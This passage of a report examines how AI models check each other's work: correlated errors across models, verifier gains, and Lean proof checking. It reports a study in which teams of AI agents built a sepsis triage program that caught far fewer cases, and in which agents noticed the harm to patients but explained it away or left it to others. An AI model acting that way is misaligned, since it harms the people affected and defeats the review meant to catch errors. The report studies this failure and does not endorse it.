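The philosopher Helen Longino gave the most detailed account in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). Evidence supports a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, and people who share an assumption rarely notice it. A community therefore needs critics who start from different assumptions. It also needs recognized places for criticism, shared standards that critics can appeal to, and enough equality that power doesn't settle disputes. Finally, the community has to respond to criticism, because criticism corrects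 nothing if authors can ignore every objection.

These accounts suggest that testing whether one model has learned to correct errors alone may hold it to a standard that no reviewer or judge meets. An appeals judge relies on the losing side's lawyers to point out errors and on two colleagues to outvote a judge who misreads the law. The medical reviewers in the 2008 trial each found about 29% of the major errors in the first paper, but three such reviewers who missed errors independently would find about 64% between them.

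However, a group can't find an error that none of its members can find. Institutions make better use of people who can detect errors, but they still need such people. CycleReviewer, the small model trained to imitate reviews, found 2% of planted errors. At that rate, it would take 60 independent reviewers to find 70%.

### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Suppose two checkers each catch 70% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss an error 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so together they catch 91%. If they have exactly the same blind spots, together they catch 70%, and the second checker is useless. In general, for two checkers that each catch a share p of the errors,

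share caught by at least one = 1 − [(1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p)]

If two checkers each catch an error with probability p = 0.7, and the correlation between their misses is ρ = 0.5, together they catch 80.5% of errors. With uncorrelated misses, they would catch 91%. The correlation can also be negative, as when a statistician and a chemist review the same paper, and then the pair can catch more than 91%.

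Litvak pooled the comments of all 11 systems in the test on psychology papers. Together they caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, compared with 71 for the best system alone. Litvak rightly concludes that the models' catches are only partly correlated, but they are still far from independent. The systems caught an average of about 54 errors each, and three or four independent checkers of that ability would have been enough to catch 93. Eleven would almost certainly have caught all 100. Some of the 11 systems were the same model at different settings. Some errors are also hard for everyone, so a panel of people would probably not be fully independent either.

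Running each general model three times caught no additional errors in this test, although Litvak did not try settings that would make the answers vary more. DeepSeekMath-V2 analysed each proof 64 times, an approach that depends on repeated checks being useful.

The pool also contained 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper. Many must have been duplicates, and an editor would still have to pick out the real problems. The figure of 93 therefore measures what the group noticed, not what it would have corrected.

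### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices would match a third of the time. Pairs of more accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when the models came from different companies.

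Models' mistakes would be expected to match more often than chance, as students' would, because exam writers choose wrong options that look tempting. But the overlap matters for correction whatever causes it. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it gave too much credit to less accurate models because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as right. It also marked down more accurate models for correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

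*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier work, so differences in the questions could account for some of the gap.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models answer 305 multiple-choice questions from memory. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

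| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Average model | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

Majority voting beat the average model by almost ten points, so a lawyer who didn't know which model was best would gain from a vote, even though the researchers conclude that voting doesn't help. But 15 models of average ability with independent errors would have reached about 98% by voting, so shared mistakes removed most of the possible benefit.

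Manrique and colleagues also say that the group "knows" the answer to nearly every question because at least one model usually got it right. This argument is weak because a right answer is useful only if someone can recognize it, and 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

### Does a different model check better?

A second checker can be independent in two ways. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) distinguishes review by a fresh session of the same model from review by a different model. A fresh session hasn't read the reasoning that led to the mistake, which could help with the blind spot that Tsui measured. But it has the same training, so it may lack the same knowledge or make the same false assumption.

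Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models as both solvers and verifiers on nine sets of problems. They measured

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

A solver can become more accurate by trying again until a verifier accepts its answer. Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Then 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the verifier accepts 70% of the wrong answers instead, the gain falls to six points.

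Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model of another family (a series of related models, such as Llama 3) check them. A model accepted another model's wrong answers more often the more similar their solutions were. Reinforcement learning on reasoning made models better at checking other families' answers but reduced what they gained from checking their own answers.

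Shared blind spots would explain this pattern, but part of it may have a simpler cause. A strong model gives few wrong answers, and those few are hard to catch. The models it checks from other families are often weaker, so they make more mistakes, including ones that are easier to catch. Strong reasoning models may also have done much of their checking already. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions by one family, Qwen3, so another check had less to add. Comparing verifiers of equal ability on the same set of answers would show how much family matters.

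Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than on questions that required factual knowledge, because checking a fact usually requires knowing it. Much peer review and legal work depends on such knowledge, so a second model may help less there.

### A team that checks less than one agent

Pooling depends on each checker actually checking. In a group, each member may leave the checking to someone else, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents do this. They gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

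One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

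The programs built by teams generally caught fewer cases than those built by one model alone. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, and about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one to five for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. How well a model behaves alone therefore does not reliably predict how well a team of its copies will behave.

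The researchers tried several remedies that resemble peer review. They paired each programmer with a reviewer, had programmers review one another, and had the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety didn't reliably work either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the authority to change anyone's code, worked better, though unevenly. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

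To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the logs of the sepsis runs. The model recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. The researchers then estimated how much of each improvement these three behaviours explained.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Difference left after accounting for the three behaviours |
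|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | +24 points | +4 points |
| Team with a safety lead | +26 points | +6 points |
| Team with a written specification | +15 points | +14 points |
| Team with both | +32 points | +12 points |

The safety lead seems to have helped mainly by getting agents to test the program and fix the problems they found. The written specification raised the score without making agents test more or notice more harm, apparently by making their individual decisions more cautious. In this report's terms, the specification is like a product of error-correction, and the lead's job is like the procedure.

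Accounting for attempted fixes changed the comparison with a single agent the most. Agents in teams sometimes noticed a problem but explained it away or left it to someone else, so noticing it was not enough. This fits Longino's requirement that a community respond to criticism. The evidence is correlational, though, and the model that labelled the logs had access to each run's outcome. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

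The study also measures a choice between two goals rather than a factual mistake, and it treats the single agent's choice as the standard. It is good evidence that mutual review can fail to make agents act on a problem, but weaker evidence about how well they would catch a false claim in a paper. Teams of different models might also behave differently.

### A check that doesn't depend on persuasion

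An AI agent can ignore or persuade a reviewer, but not a proof assistant. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to translate the proof of the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

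The translation exposed problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the 1986 proof relied on an assertion that has counterexamples. The theorem is still true, but Axiom had to prove it another way.

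This is error correction on new material, and it went beyond the existing literature, which contained the mistake. A model that imitated the 1986 argument perfectly would have repeated the false assertion, and Lean would have rejected it. The agents still needed mathematical skill, because a rejection doesn't supply a new proof. But the system could tolerate agents that were often wrong or overconfident, because nothing entered the final proof without passing Lean's check.

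The check shows only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. No proof of that statement would pass. The more dangerous mistake is a true statement that is weaker than the paper's claim. Xena reports that OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 mathematical results in October 2026, and that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

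Even reading the statement can take a lot of work. The definitions behind the classification theorem take up about 5,600 lines. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit no general family, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these carefully. According to the post, the strongest evidence that they are right is that Axiom's proof goes through.

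### Which parts of the institution exist so far

Developers have reproduced the division of labour most fully. They can easily have one model write, another review and a third judge the review. They can also give every agent the same written standard and, as with the safety lead, give one agent the power to enforce it. In mathematics, they have gone further than human institutions usually do, because a proof assistant checks every line against its standard and rejects the proof if any line fails.

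Models from different companies are only partly independent. They catch some different errors, but their mistakes overlap, and the overlap grows as the models improve. They learn from much of the same text, so they may share the background assumptions that Longino wanted outsiders to challenge. Adding more models is not a reliable way to get that outside view. Checks based on experiments, original records or people with different experience are more likely to provide it.

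Systems of AI checkers also only partly reproduce the obligation to answer objections. An author who ignores a journal's reviewers risks rejection, and a lower court that ignores a higher one risks reversal. Ignoring an AI reviewer has no such consequence unless the developer adds one, and adding one would make matters worse if the reviewer invents faults.

Teams of AI agents also mostly lack a lasting public record. The Supreme Court's decision to overrule *Swift* bound federal courts across the country, but a correction made by a team of agents is usually lost when the run ends, unless someone saves it in the team's instructions or uses it in training. Later teams may then repeat the mistake, and outsiders can't see the correction to challenge it.

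Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, argue that people should trust AI agents to produce knowledge only if, among other conditions, the agents' claims are open to refutation. They also warn that human review of the agents' work could become obsolete. In fields outside mathematics, where no program can check most arguments, that would remove some of the critics least likely to share the models' blind spots.
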